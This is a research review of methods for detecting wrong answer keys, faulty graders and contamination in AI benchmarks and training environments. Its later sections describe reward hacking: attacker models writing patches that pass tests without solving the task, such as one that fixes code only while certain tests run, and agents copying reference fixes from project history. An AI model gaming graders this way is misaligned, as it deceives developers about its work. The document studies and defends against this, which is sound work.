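Land and Bikel began with 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain factual multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. The other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) test judgement. Each of their items has a request and two or four responses, one of which is marked as best in the answer key. Developers use them to test reward models, which score responses during training and so serve as graders.

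The panel had 108 generative models and six reward models, all from 2023 to 2026. The researchers left out near-duplicates, meaning models whose pattern of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's. To measure success, they needed to know which answer keys were wrong, but people could not check 20,000 items. So they had GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models on both sides, then label each item as correctly keyed, wrongly keyed or a matter of taste.

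The table compares the forced-ceiling test with other ways of ranking the same items. Average precision scores the whole ranking, and is 1 if every wrongly keyed item comes before every sound one. The other columns give the share of the first 100 and first 200 items that are wrongly keyed.

| Ranking method | Average precision | First 100 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 0.843 | 98.0% | 95.0% |
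| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 0.761 | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on GPT-5.4's labels | 0.717 | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Ceiling from the free fit | 0.703 | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Low correlation with the other items | 0.694 | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Discrimination from a two-parameter fit | 0.642 | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 0.533 | 80.0% | 73.5% |

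The forced-ceiling test performs best, but counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key trails it by only seven items in the first 200. A developer could do that count in a spreadsheet, so the forced-ceiling test may not be worth the extra work for a one-off review. The ordinary correlation matches the forced-ceiling test over the first 100 items but falls behind further down the list. Counting disagreement among all 114 models does much worse, as the example with models A and E suggests, because weak models fail hard items as well as wrongly keyed ones.

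These percentages exclude the items that GPT-5.4 called a matter of taste, although a reviewer working down the list would have to read those too. If they are counted as faulty, 81.0% of the 874 items with a positive Δℓ are faulty, compared with 78.6% of the first 874 in the ranking by the ten strongest models. By the same labels, about 3% of the remaining 18,290 items, or roughly 550, are also faulty, so the test finds a little over half of the faults.

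Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels that kept the full range of ability. The share of wrongly keyed items in the first 100 hardly changed with 57 models (97%), then fell to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, the plain disagreement count did better, at 75%. Because fewer than ten models remained, it included all of them regardless of strength. These results give no reason to prefer a fitted curve to a simple count for the small panels that developers run on training tasks.

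### Where the wrong keys came from

The share of items with a positive Δℓ varied from under 1% in the GSM8K questions to 32% in the hard chat section of RM-Bench. RM-Bench's item design explains much of the difference. Each hard item pairs a very short response that has no planted errors with a long, well-formatted one that does, to test whether a reward model prefers style to substance. The short response is often too short to be useful. In one item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The keyed response only restates the request in a single sentence, while the rejected response contains working code.

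Some of the wrong keys come from another grader that accepted a wrong answer. Each code item in RM-Bench pairs a program that passed a set of unit tests with one that failed them, and the key names the program that passed. One task asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts, and the keyed program ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount);`. JavaScript evaluates that expression to its last value only, so for an input of 3 the function returns 2 instead of [1, 2]. The unit tests didn't catch this bug, but strong models detected it when they compared the two programs, so the item's response curve fell.

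Benchmarks also copy errors from one another. The correct answer to a calculus problem about a hawk that drops its prey is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, turned the problem into a ten-option question with the wrong answer key, 198.7. JudgeBench copied this key, so it labels a response that gives 198.7 as better than one that gives 202.7, though both are wrong.

### Labels that depend on strong models

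The 95% figure measures agreement with GPT-5.4, whose labels are not independent of the score. Δℓ is high when strong models reject the key. GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, and it labels a key wrong after reading other strong models' arguments. If a shared mistake leads these models to reject a correct key, GPT-5.4 will probably reject it too, and the false alarm will count as a success.

Land and Bikel refitted everything without GPT-5.4 in the panel, and the ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.999). GPT-5.4's own answers therefore have almost no effect on the score, but the other 113 models may still share its biases. The researchers also read every item outside GPQA with a Δℓ above 0.05. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real faults but sometimes upheld an answer key when the choice was a matter of taste. On one item, which asked for ten palindromes, it seems to have accepted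 other models' miscounts and wrongly upheld the key. This review makes the flags more credible, although the 95% comes from GPT-5.4's labels.

GPQA shows what a shared mistake could look like. Experts wrote its questions, and Land and Bikel treated all its keys as correct because checking them takes specialist knowledge. Six of the 165 questions still had a positive Δℓ. Weak models guessed roughly at random on these, while strong models converged on the same plausible wrong option, so the curve fell as it does for a wrong key. Some of the six keys may be wrong, and only one of the six questions reached the first 200. The models' answers alone can't show which keys are wrong, so the researchers treat a high Δℓ as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

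### Items on which every model agrees

Before fitting curves, Land and Bikel removed 137 items with tied or invalid answers and 1,685 on which all the generative models gave the same answer. The second group is useless for this test because a rising and a falling curve fit such items equally well, as the last two rows of the six-model table show.

All the generative models rejected the keyed answer on 27 of the 1,685 items. The researchers read these by hand and judged 22 to be wrongly keyed, five to be matters of taste, and none to be simply hard. That makes sense for items with two or four options, because guessing alone would lead some of the 108 models to the keyed answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to programming tasks, where every model can fail because the task is difficult.

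Every generative model chose the keyed answer on the other items, which numbered well over 1,600. Leaving these out is reasonable in a search for wrong keys, because a key that matches every model's answer is probably right. But like the correlations, the test cannot detect a grader that passes everything.

### A model that agrees with wrong keys

An auditor can also use a list of wrongly keyed items to test models. A model may pass a sound item because it is able or because it has seen the answer, but ability makes it less likely to pass a wrongly keyed one. A model that passes many wrongly keyed items may therefore have seen the answers.

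Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, while the other reward models did so on 38%. On the factual questions, no reward model agreed with wrong keys unusually often. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's 40 million training pairs, which come from public preference data, may overlap with the benchmarks (contamination), or that its developers may have tuned their data and selected models to suit these benchmarks. A model could also share the bias that produced the bad keys, such as a bias toward long answers. The training data for this version is not public, so outsiders cannot check for overlap.

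An earlier version's training data did have such an overlap. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the RewardBench team warned the developers about roughly 5,000 training prompts that might also appear in the benchmark. The developers removed most of the overlap and retrained, and the scores went up. Overlapping data doesn't always inflate a score, which is one more reason to treat the 78% as grounds for investigation rather than proof.

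Contamination also affects the ability scale, which assumes that models of equal ability have an equal chance on each item. Comparing models that have seen an item with equally able models that have not would test this assumption, but nobody knows exactly which models have seen which items, and newer models tend to be both stronger and more exposed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each model both the original wording and a paraphrase. A model with the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the item does better on the original. This test needs new runs of every model, whereas checking for wrong answer keys needs only the results already collected.

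### Flawed items with rising curves

A steeply rising curve, like a positive correlation, does not show that an item is sound. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for questions that appear online, options that give the answer away without the question, and breaches of 19 rules for writing exam questions. They then ran ten models on the items and estimated each item's discrimination.

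| Flaw | Average discrimination with the flaw | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appears online | 1.324 | 1.273 |
| Options give the answer away | 1.253 | 1.284 |
| Two or more writing errors | 1.271 | 1.330 |

Balepur and colleagues write that items with giveaway options or writing errors have higher discrimination, but in these averages their discrimination is lower. Flawed items do have higher discrimination on some individual benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, items with two or more writing errors average 1.376 and the others 1.366. All the gaps in the table are below 5%, far too small to separate flawed items from sound ones.

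Strong models may be better at exploiting clues in the options, and a question that has leaked online may favour newer models, which also tend to be stronger. Many of the writing errors are mild, such as numerical options in the wrong order, and 83% of the items had at least two. The errors still lowered accuracy, which averaged 75% on those items and 83% on the rest. In the fitted curves, they mainly make a question look slightly harder.

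## The view that a few reference models make a useful admission test

Fitted curves lose their advantage over a simple count when a panel shrinks to seven models, and NVIDIA suggests a panel of only five. Developers with panels this small use them as an admission test. Before training on an environment, they have a few reference models attempt its tasks and look for results that make no sense.

The case for an admission test is largely about money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A developer who trains on a broken task therefore usually wastes more on computing than the task cost to buy, not counting any harm from what the model learns.

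The check takes little compute compared with a training run. NVIDIA's *Add a New Environment* calls for one modest model to make 16 attempts at each of at least 500 tasks, or at least 8,000 attempts. It also suggests training on 64 tasks per step with 16 attempts at each, which is 1,024 attempts per step. A check of 500 tasks therefore needs about as many attempts as eight training steps, and a training run can last for hundreds of steps.

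### NVIDIA's reward profiling

NVIDIA calls the check "reward profiling" and says its purpose is to ensure the "rough software correctness" of a new benchmark. NVIDIA suggests the same steps for training environments. The developer starts with a small open model (one whose weights anyone can download). If that model scores about 30% or more, it is good enough for the check. If not, the developer tries larger ones, which in February 2026 meant the 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and then Kimi K2 or GLM-4.7. If no open model gets a meaningful score, the benchmark may be very hard or the software may have a bug.

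NVIDIA next runs closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. It expects them to score at least as well as the open ones and treats a lower score as a possible sign of a bug. This tests for inversions, but it compares scores on the whole benchmark, so it can easily miss faults in individual tasks. Suppose a closed model passes 80% of the sound tasks and an open model 60%, while on tasks with a wrong answer key the closed model passes 10% and the open one 50%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the closed model still leads by 76.5% to 59.5%. It falls behind only when more than a third of the keys are wrong.

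The rule works better for finding faults that affect nearly every task. NVIDIA recommends running both instruct models, which answer directly, and thinking models, which write out their reasoning first. A grader that mistook the reasoning for the answer would fail a thinking model on almost every task, and the developer would notice at once.

NVIDIA tells developers to read individual attempts, including some of each model's failures. For an existing benchmark, developers should first reproduce the published scores with the original software, so they can tell an old problem from one they have introduced. They should also repeat the benchmark on the best open model until the variance falls below 1%. This makes the score stable, but a bad grader can also produce a stable score.

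NVIDIA's current documentation still includes the page on adding a benchmark, though the page's list of models is dated. NVIDIA has also written up the procedure as instructions for coding agents, which describe the panel mainly by type: the model to be trained, an open instruct model, an open thinking model and a closed model. The newer guidance focuses more on individual tasks. NVIDIA's *Benchmarks* points developers to a command that calculates how much results vary on each task, and warns that a score is "only as reliable as the verifier behind it".

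Some faults will not appear in a small test. Auriel W describes a simulated sales database that returns out-of-date records when many requests arrive at once. A sales agent then makes sensible decisions based on wrong information, fails, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. A few reference models running on an otherwise idle server would probably never trigger this fault. Auriel W's rule of thumb, which comes from reading attempts, is that the developer should fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail.

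### Revising a task until the stronger model wins

*CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the admission test to each task and uses the result to rewrite the task. Its system produces terminal tasks, which a model solves by typing commands and editing files. An authoring agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro searches the web for a real engineering problem, then writes the instructions, starting files and tests. The system confirms that all the tests fail before any work is done. The agent then solves the task itself to show that a solution can pass.

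Next, two reference models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller, weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each attempt the task once, with a limit of 100 steps and 30 minutes. There are four possible outcomes.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Keeps the task |
| Passes | Passes | Looks for shortcuts, or makes the task harder |
| Fails | Fails | Checks whether the task is solvable, the instructions are clear and the tests are right |
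| Fails | Passes | Looks for leaked answers, results that change from run to run, and misleading wording |

In the last three cases, the authoring agent reads both attempts, revises the task, repeats the earlier checks and sends the task back to the two models. If the task has not reached the first outcome after 50 rounds, the system discards it.

Only 19% of the tasks reached the target in the first round, although every one had passed the earlier checks. The most common problem was that both models passed. After revision, the system kept 96%.

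Meng and colleagues also built a version that uses three reference models from different developers and keeps a task if at least one model passes and at least one fails. The result doesn't depend on which models pass, so this version would keep a task that only the weakest model solved and can't screen out inversions.

To see whether the revisions improved training, the researchers made four sets of 1,300 tasks and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each task twice. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the attempts that passed, and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of terminal tasks.

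| How the system made the tasks | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No feedback from reference models | 22.47% |
| Feedback from one model | 24.34% |
| Three models that must disagree | 29.21% |
| Stronger model must pass, weaker must fail | 31.09% |

The model scored 7.87% before training and 32.58% after training on the full collection of 5,431 tasks, and a newer Qwen model rose from about 39% to 47.57%.

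These substantial gains suggest that tasks whose difficulty falls between two models' abilities make good training material. They are weaker evidence about the graders. A model that imitates a strong model's passing attempts doesn't search for its own ways to pass, so it has less opportunity than a model trained by reinforcement learning to learn to exploit a loose test. The comparison also doesn't show how many tasks in each set had faulty graders.

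### One inversion in detail

The text of *CalibForge* doesn't give the number of inversions. The most common way to miss the target was for both models to pass, so inversions must have made up less than half of the 81% of tasks that missed it in the first round. Meng and colleagues don't break down the causes either, but they describe one case.

The task was to repair the encryption in a password manager while keeping old entries readable. The stronger model put the password, notes and other sensitive fields into one record and encrypted the whole record. This solution was valid, but the tests rejected it because they required each field to be encrypted separately. The weaker model happened to encrypt the fields separately and passed. The authoring agent discovered the wrong rejection because the weaker model had passed and the stronger one had failed.

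The agent rewrote the tests to accept any storage layout, and in a later round the stronger model passed and the weaker one failed. Accepting more layouts could explain why the stronger model now passed, but it should not have made the weaker one fail. The new tests may also have checked the encryption more strictly, or the weaker model may just have done worse on its next attempt. With one attempt per round, we can't tell from the outcomes alone which explanation is right.

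Another case shows why it helps to read attempts as well as count passes. Three models had to compare two exports of a customer database, one of which had an extra column, and all three failed. Each reported the extra column as a change to the customer's record, but the tests counted it only as a change to the database's structure. Their shared interpretation suggested that the instructions were ambiguous rather than that the models had made three separate mistakes. After the agent clarified the rule, two of the three passed.

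### Passing the admission test by luck

A task gets up to 50 chances to produce the right pattern, and one is enough. Suppose the two models are in fact equally good at a task and each passes with probability p. The chance that the supposedly stronger one passes while the other fails is p(1 − p) in each round. If the revisions change nothing and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing this pattern at least once in n rounds is

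1 − (1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ

| Pass rate of both models | One round | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 16% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9% | 61% | 99% |
| 98% | 2% | 18% | 63% |

So even a task that both models nearly always pass would probably be admitted eventually, with a record showing that the stronger model passed and the weaker one failed.

Meng and colleagues report that 15% of tasks finished successfully with one recorded round, just over half within five rounds and 93% within twenty. These results resemble those of a process with a fixed 14% chance of success per round, which would give 14%, 53% and 95%. Two equally good models that each pass 83% of the time would produce that 14% chance.

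This resemblance doesn't prove that the revisions were useless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is presumably better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on many of the tasks, and a mixture of tasks that improve at different speeds could produce the same figures. The training results are also evidence against pure luck. Because the system kept nearly every task, it can't have gained much by discarding bad ones, so the revisions probably made the tasks more useful. But the 96% could have arisen even if the tasks hadn't improved, and the final round is weak evidence about any single task.

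A developer could largely solve this problem with one more test after the last revision. Suppose each model makes eight new attempts, and the task gets in only if the stronger model passes at least six and the weaker one at most two. Two equally good models that pass half the time would meet this standard by luck about 2% of the time, compared with 25% if each made only one attempt. If the stronger model's true pass rate is 90% and the weaker one's is 10%, the task would get in about 93% of the time. The developer must run this test only once, since repeating it until the task gets in would bring back the original problem.

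### When the author is also the stronger model

A second weakness, which new attempts would not remove, is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes the tasks and serves as the stronger reference model. If it gets a file format wrong, it may write that mistake into the tests and then repeat it when it attempts the task. It would then pass, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash may fail because it read the format correctly, and the flawed task would look like a sound one that separates a strong model from a weak one. A stronger model from another developer would be less likely to make the same mistake.

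The revisions can also introduce faults. In one published case, both models repaired a file of corrupted transactions because the instructions named the two types of corruption and gave a worked example. The authoring agent replaced this with a general statement that records might have structural problems or invalid values. The weaker model then failed, and the system kept the task. Here the files and the layout specification apparently contained enough information to work out the repair. In other tasks, removing detail could leave the tests checking for something that nobody could infer, and the model that wrote the tests would have the best chance of guessing it.

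More generally, a profile is good evidence about a task only if nobody has adjusted the task to produce it. An inversion in a new task may reveal a bad grader, as it did with the password manager. But once an agent has revised the task until the inversion disappears, the same two models are bound to give a normal result. For independent evidence, an auditor has to use models that weren't used in the revisions.

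Even the record of which tasks met the rule needs checking. Meng and colleagues later found that 37 of the 1,300 tasks from the three-model version had never produced the required mix of passes and failures. They removed these tasks from the final collection, but the training comparison above still includes them.

### Tasks that models almost never pass

Developers are particularly suspicious of tasks with a pass rate of zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, as well as the rule of one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee would still keep some tasks at 0%, because the model may learn to solve them later in training.

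Zero passes is stronger evidence of a low pass rate when there are more attempts. After 16 straight failures, the true pass rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After 64 the upper limit is 4.6%, and after 128 it is 2.3%. A rule that requires at least one success in 64 attempts would reject a sound task with a true pass rate of 2% about 27% of the time.

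A developer can first rule out failures that have nothing to do with the task. NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks* describes software that looks for problems such as failed calls to the model, empty responses and missing records. It flags a task if at least two attempts can be checked and every checkable attempt has a problem, or if no call to the model succeeded in any attempt. These checks can show that a broken connection caused a row of zeros. They don't assess whether answers are correct, so if the attempts ran normally, someone still has to find out whether the task is hard or the grader is wrong.

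The best evidence on that question comes from OpenAI and its audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems that o3 did not consistently solve. These 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The 82 faulty problems fell into three groups, as shares of the 138:

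- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution and so rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had not mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One problem concerns a function in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The project's own solution fixed three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the problem description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed because of the other two.

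This result is impressive because people had already checked the problems. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates to select 500 good ones. Examining a model's failures still uncovered at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the final set.

However, the 59.4% doesn't apply directly to tasks with a pass rate near zero, because the 138 problems include some that o3 solved part of the time, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for those o3 never solved. The audit also didn't cover the other 362 problems, so we can't tell how much more common faults are among the hard ones. The rate could be quite different in a new set of environments, where many tasks may be hard simply because the developer wanted them to be.

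OpenAI used more than pass rates in its later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Human reviewers judged 249 of these to be broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, put the number at 200. About 70% or 87% of the flags were correct, depending on which count is right.

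The same audit shows how many broken tasks a search for low pass rates can miss. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark, so they failed 19.7% of it, while the lower count puts broken tasks at 27.4%. Even if every failure fell on a broken task, the models would still have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some had tests that accepted incomplete work, but the lower count puts only 4.1% of the benchmark in that category. The models must therefore also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

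A single pass is thus weak evidence that a hard task is sound, and it can have a large effect on training. Under the GRPO formula, one pass among n attempts gets a value of √(n − 1), which is about 3.9 for 16 attempts and 7.9 for 64. A developer who admits a task because one attempt in 64 succeeded should read that attempt before training on the task, in case the model guessed a hidden function name or exploited a gap in the tests.

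## The view that a grader must be tested by running solutions

A pass doesn't prove that the work is right, so Rajan tests graders directly by running wrong solutions through them. Rajan also found that models pass tasks with loose tests more often than other tasks, but something other than the loose tests seems to explain most of the difference.

### How the audit identifies a hackable task

The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each one, a language model acts as the attacker. It receives the problem description, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which show it what not to write. It then proposes up to three patches (sets of code changes) that should pass the tests without solving the problem. The audit runs every patch for which the attacker rates its confidence at 7 out of 10 or higher.

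A patch that passes may be correct, so the audit compares it with the reference solution. A program first discards any patch whose changed lines match the reference solution's, ignoring spaces and comments. For the remaining patches, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and notes which of these the problem description mentions. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to exclude inputs whose results vary between runs, and once on each patch. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one patch passes the tests but gives a different result from the reference solution on any of these inputs.

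Some of these patches are blatant. One task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires code that returns the contents of a block of memory. The attacker's patch returns the text `b'memoryview'` for every block, and it still passes the tests. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy checks which test is running and applies the fix only during two particular tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches, and 25 of them passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference solution, which left 11 hackable tasks. Rajan then repeated the attack with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without it.

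| Attacker | Tasks it could pass | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt, three runs | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

The rate more than doubles with a stronger attacker, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also doesn't show how often models submit wrong work in practice. The attacker sees the tests, which are normally hidden from a model attempting SWE-bench, and every model might solve a hackable task honestly.

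Comparing passing patches with the reference solution matters most when the attacker hasn't seen the excerpt. In those runs, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker had seen the excerpt and knew what to avoid. If a fix is only a line or two long, the easiest way to pass the tests is to do the task. An auditor who counted every passing patch as an exploit would wrongly flag many sound tasks.

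Rajan found that repairs to a grader also need to be tested by running solutions. A model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed the reference solution. Adding them would have replaced a wrong acceptance with a wrong rejection. A second model judged that the new tests had repaired seven hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had repaired only one.

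### Pass rates on hackable tasks

If loose tests accept wrong solutions, models should pass hackable tasks more often than sound tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan looked for this effect in the public results of 134 SWE-bench submissions, each of which combines a model with software that lets it edit and run code.

The difficulty ratings come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) and are software developers' estimates of how long each fix would take, not measured times. The bands are broad. Of the 500 tasks, 196 are rated at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at over an hour.

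On the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run, the submissions had an average pass rate of 63.5%, compared with 25.7% on the other 21. Comparing only tasks with the same difficulty rating reduces the gap from 37.8 to 28.6 percentage points. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the hackable tasks happen to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly every submission will do better on them. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily a random choice of tasks could produce the same gap. Suppose four equally difficult tasks have average pass rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, and an audit flags the first two. The gap between the flagged and unflagged averages is 85 − 25 = 60 points. There are six ways to pick two tasks out of four, and only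 the audit's choice gives a gap that large, so a random pick would match it one time in six. More models would make the four averages more precise, but there would still be only six ways to pick two tasks.

Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of 28 tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the hackable tasks. At most one set had a gap of 28.6 points or more. The result was the same when the random sets also matched the hackable tasks in reference solution size. By this test, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

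But the hackable tasks also differ from the rest because an attacker can hack a task only if it can pass it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't pass 17 of the 49 tasks. Flagging all 32 tasks that it could pass, hackable or not, gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost as large as before. Rajan therefore drew new random sets that also matched the hackable tasks on whether the attacker could pass them. About 9% of these sets had a gap of at least 28.6 points (p = 0.09).

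| Flagged tasks | Gap in points | Submissions with a positive gap | p, matched on rated difficulty | p, also matched on whether the attacker could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, any passing patch (14) | 14.1 | 123 | 0.08 | not given |
| Sonnet 4, hackable (11) | 7.6 | 109 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5, any passing patch (32) | 27.1 | 131 | 0.001 | not applicable |
| Sonnet 5.5, hackable (28) | 28.6 | 130 | under 0.001 | 0.09 |
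| Sonnet 5.5, hackable in at least two of three runs (29) | 30.9 | 129 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

The p-value of 0.09 doesn't show that loose tests have no effect. Of the 32 tasks that the attacker could pass, 28 were hackable, so each random set could differ from the real one by at most four tasks, which leaves very little to compare. Pooling the three runs leaves ten tasks for comparison, because 39 were passable in at least one run and 29 of those were hackable in at least two. The gap is then 30.9 points (p = 0.014). Rajan considers the remaining effect real but modest. That seems fair, although the result rests on those ten tasks and on one of several ways of choosing which tasks to flag.

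### The result that Rajan withdrew

The first version of Rajan's audit, from June 2026, relied more on the pass rates. It classed as hackable all 14 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 could pass, and found that submissions did 14.1 points better on them. Rajan offered this as evidence that, on such tasks, models submit wrong work that passes. Of the 134 submissions, 123 did better on the hackable tasks. If each submission were an independent coin toss, the chance of so many doing better would be about 2 in 10²⁵.

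The November revision still reports the number but no longer presents it as validation. Rajan compared the passing patches with the reference solutions and found that three of the 14 tasks were false alarms. Without them, the gap fell to 7.6 points. They had widened it because models often pass them, presumably with correct fixes. Rajan also compared the original 14 with random sets of tasks of the same rated difficulty, and 8% of those sets had a gap at least as large. The revision concludes that "a leaderboard correlation alone cannot validate an audit."

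In the original argument, Rajan also did not examine whether the patches that passed were wrong. No choice of random sets could make up for this, because the 134 submissions' results show only which tasks each one passed.

### Four causes of an implausibly high pass rate

The pass rate of django-11451, one of the three false alarms, can fit several explanations. Django made a needless database query when someone tried to log in without a username, and the reference solution adds two lines that stop the login early. Rajan's first version took the attacker's success as a sign of loose tests. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, suggest contamination instead, because agents solve the task 71.8% of the time, more often than its predicted difficulty implies. But the problem description nearly states the fix, so the task may just be easy.

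The statistical evidence for contamination is weak here. Krsteski and Meyer predicted that the task would be 0.05 standard deviations harder than the benchmark's average, but it was 0.51 easier, a difference of 0.56. Their predictions have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with actual difficulty. At that accuracy, prediction error alone should leave more than a quarter of all tasks at least this much easier than predicted.

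OpenAI found more direct evidence of memory when it gave GPT-5.2 part of the task's description and asked for the fix. The model produced the same two lines. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the lines earlier in the function. There they would block every login on a site whose code passes the user's identifier under a field name other than `username`, such as `email`. The model may have remembered the fix imperfectly or worked most of it out from the description.

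An auditor can separate the four main explanations with three further observations.

| Cause of the high pass rate | Passing patches on new inputs | Pass rate on a changed version with sound tests | Time developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose grader | Some give wrong results | Falls | Any |
| Memorised answer | Work | Falls | Any |
| Easy task, correctly rated | Work | Stays high | Within the rated range |
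| Overrated difficulty | Work | Stays high | Below the rated range |

Running the panel's passing patches on new inputs distinguishes a loose grader from the other three causes. The patches have to be the panel's own, because an attacker's wrong patch shows only that the tests are loose, not that the panel benefited. An easy first step is to run more of the existing tests, since SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project changed along with the fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the projects' test files on patches from three coding tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed.

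Changing a task shows whether a model passed it by recalling a memorised answer or because the task was easy or overrated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a test on 89 programming tasks, with the requirements or starting code changed and the reference solutions and tests updated to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of its attempts at the originals but only 62.5% of its attempts at the changed versions. Some of the drop could come from the new versions being harder. To rule this out, an auditor could give both versions to a model trained before the originals appeared. A passing attempt sometimes reveals memorisation by itself. In one case, a model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests used, although the instructions mentioned none of them.

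A close match with the reference solution doesn't prove that a model remembered it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can work out the same fix from the description, or remember the idea and write it differently. They instead look for signs that the model saw the fix in training. They first give the model the code that comes before an unusual word in a project and check whether it produces that exact word. If guesses succeed 10% of the time, a model would get six or more of 20 prompts right by luck only about 1% of the time, so that many hits suggest that it trained on the project. They then check whether the project's code still contained the fix, or an equivalent, at the model's training cutoff.

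On the SWE-bench Verified tasks rated at one to four hours, leaving out the exposed tasks lowered the pass rates of the top ten submissions by more than 20% of their original value. That band has at most 45 tasks, so a few can change the result a lot. Exposure also doesn't prove that a model remembered anything, and the older fixes most likely to be in training data may be easier or harder than the others. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix.

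Timing developers on the task shows whether it is overrated or just easy. Suppose the rating is 15 minutes to an hour. If developers who know the code need 20 minutes, the rating is right and the task is at the easy end of that range. If they need five minutes, the raters overestimated it. Developers might also take the full hour while models pass easily, much as happened with some of the Dutch word puzzles. None of these results would be a reason to change the grader.

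Causes can also occur together. Astropy-13236, the task with the patch that checks which test is running, has loose tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 could also quote from memory the code and comment that the task's fix deletes. Older copies of Astropy contain those lines, so quoting them shows that the model had seen the project, but not necessarily the fix.

Running solutions can't detect an answer that the model looked up. Some environments leave the project's later history on the computer, where a model can find the fix and copy it. The copied patch works on every input because it is the reference solution, so an auditor has to read the attempts to find the copying. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read 3,810 passing attempts for evidence that the passes were unearned. They confirmed that Claude Fable 5 had exploited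 the environment or grader in at least one pass on 36 of 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Across the benchmarks they studied, one of the main ways models did this was by getting reference solutions from the project history. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand, and the language models' verdicts matched all 31 labels on which the two agreed.

### Replies to the sceptics

The simplest reply to Rajan is that the sample is small and narrow. The audit used the first 50 tasks in the dataset, minus one whose reference solution failed in Rajan's setup. All 49 come from Astropy and Django, two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 13% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from about 43% to 70% for a single run of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Rajan reports a standard deviation of only 1.2 points for the stronger attacker, but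 that measures how much the rate varies between attacks on the same tasks, not how much it would differ on other tasks.

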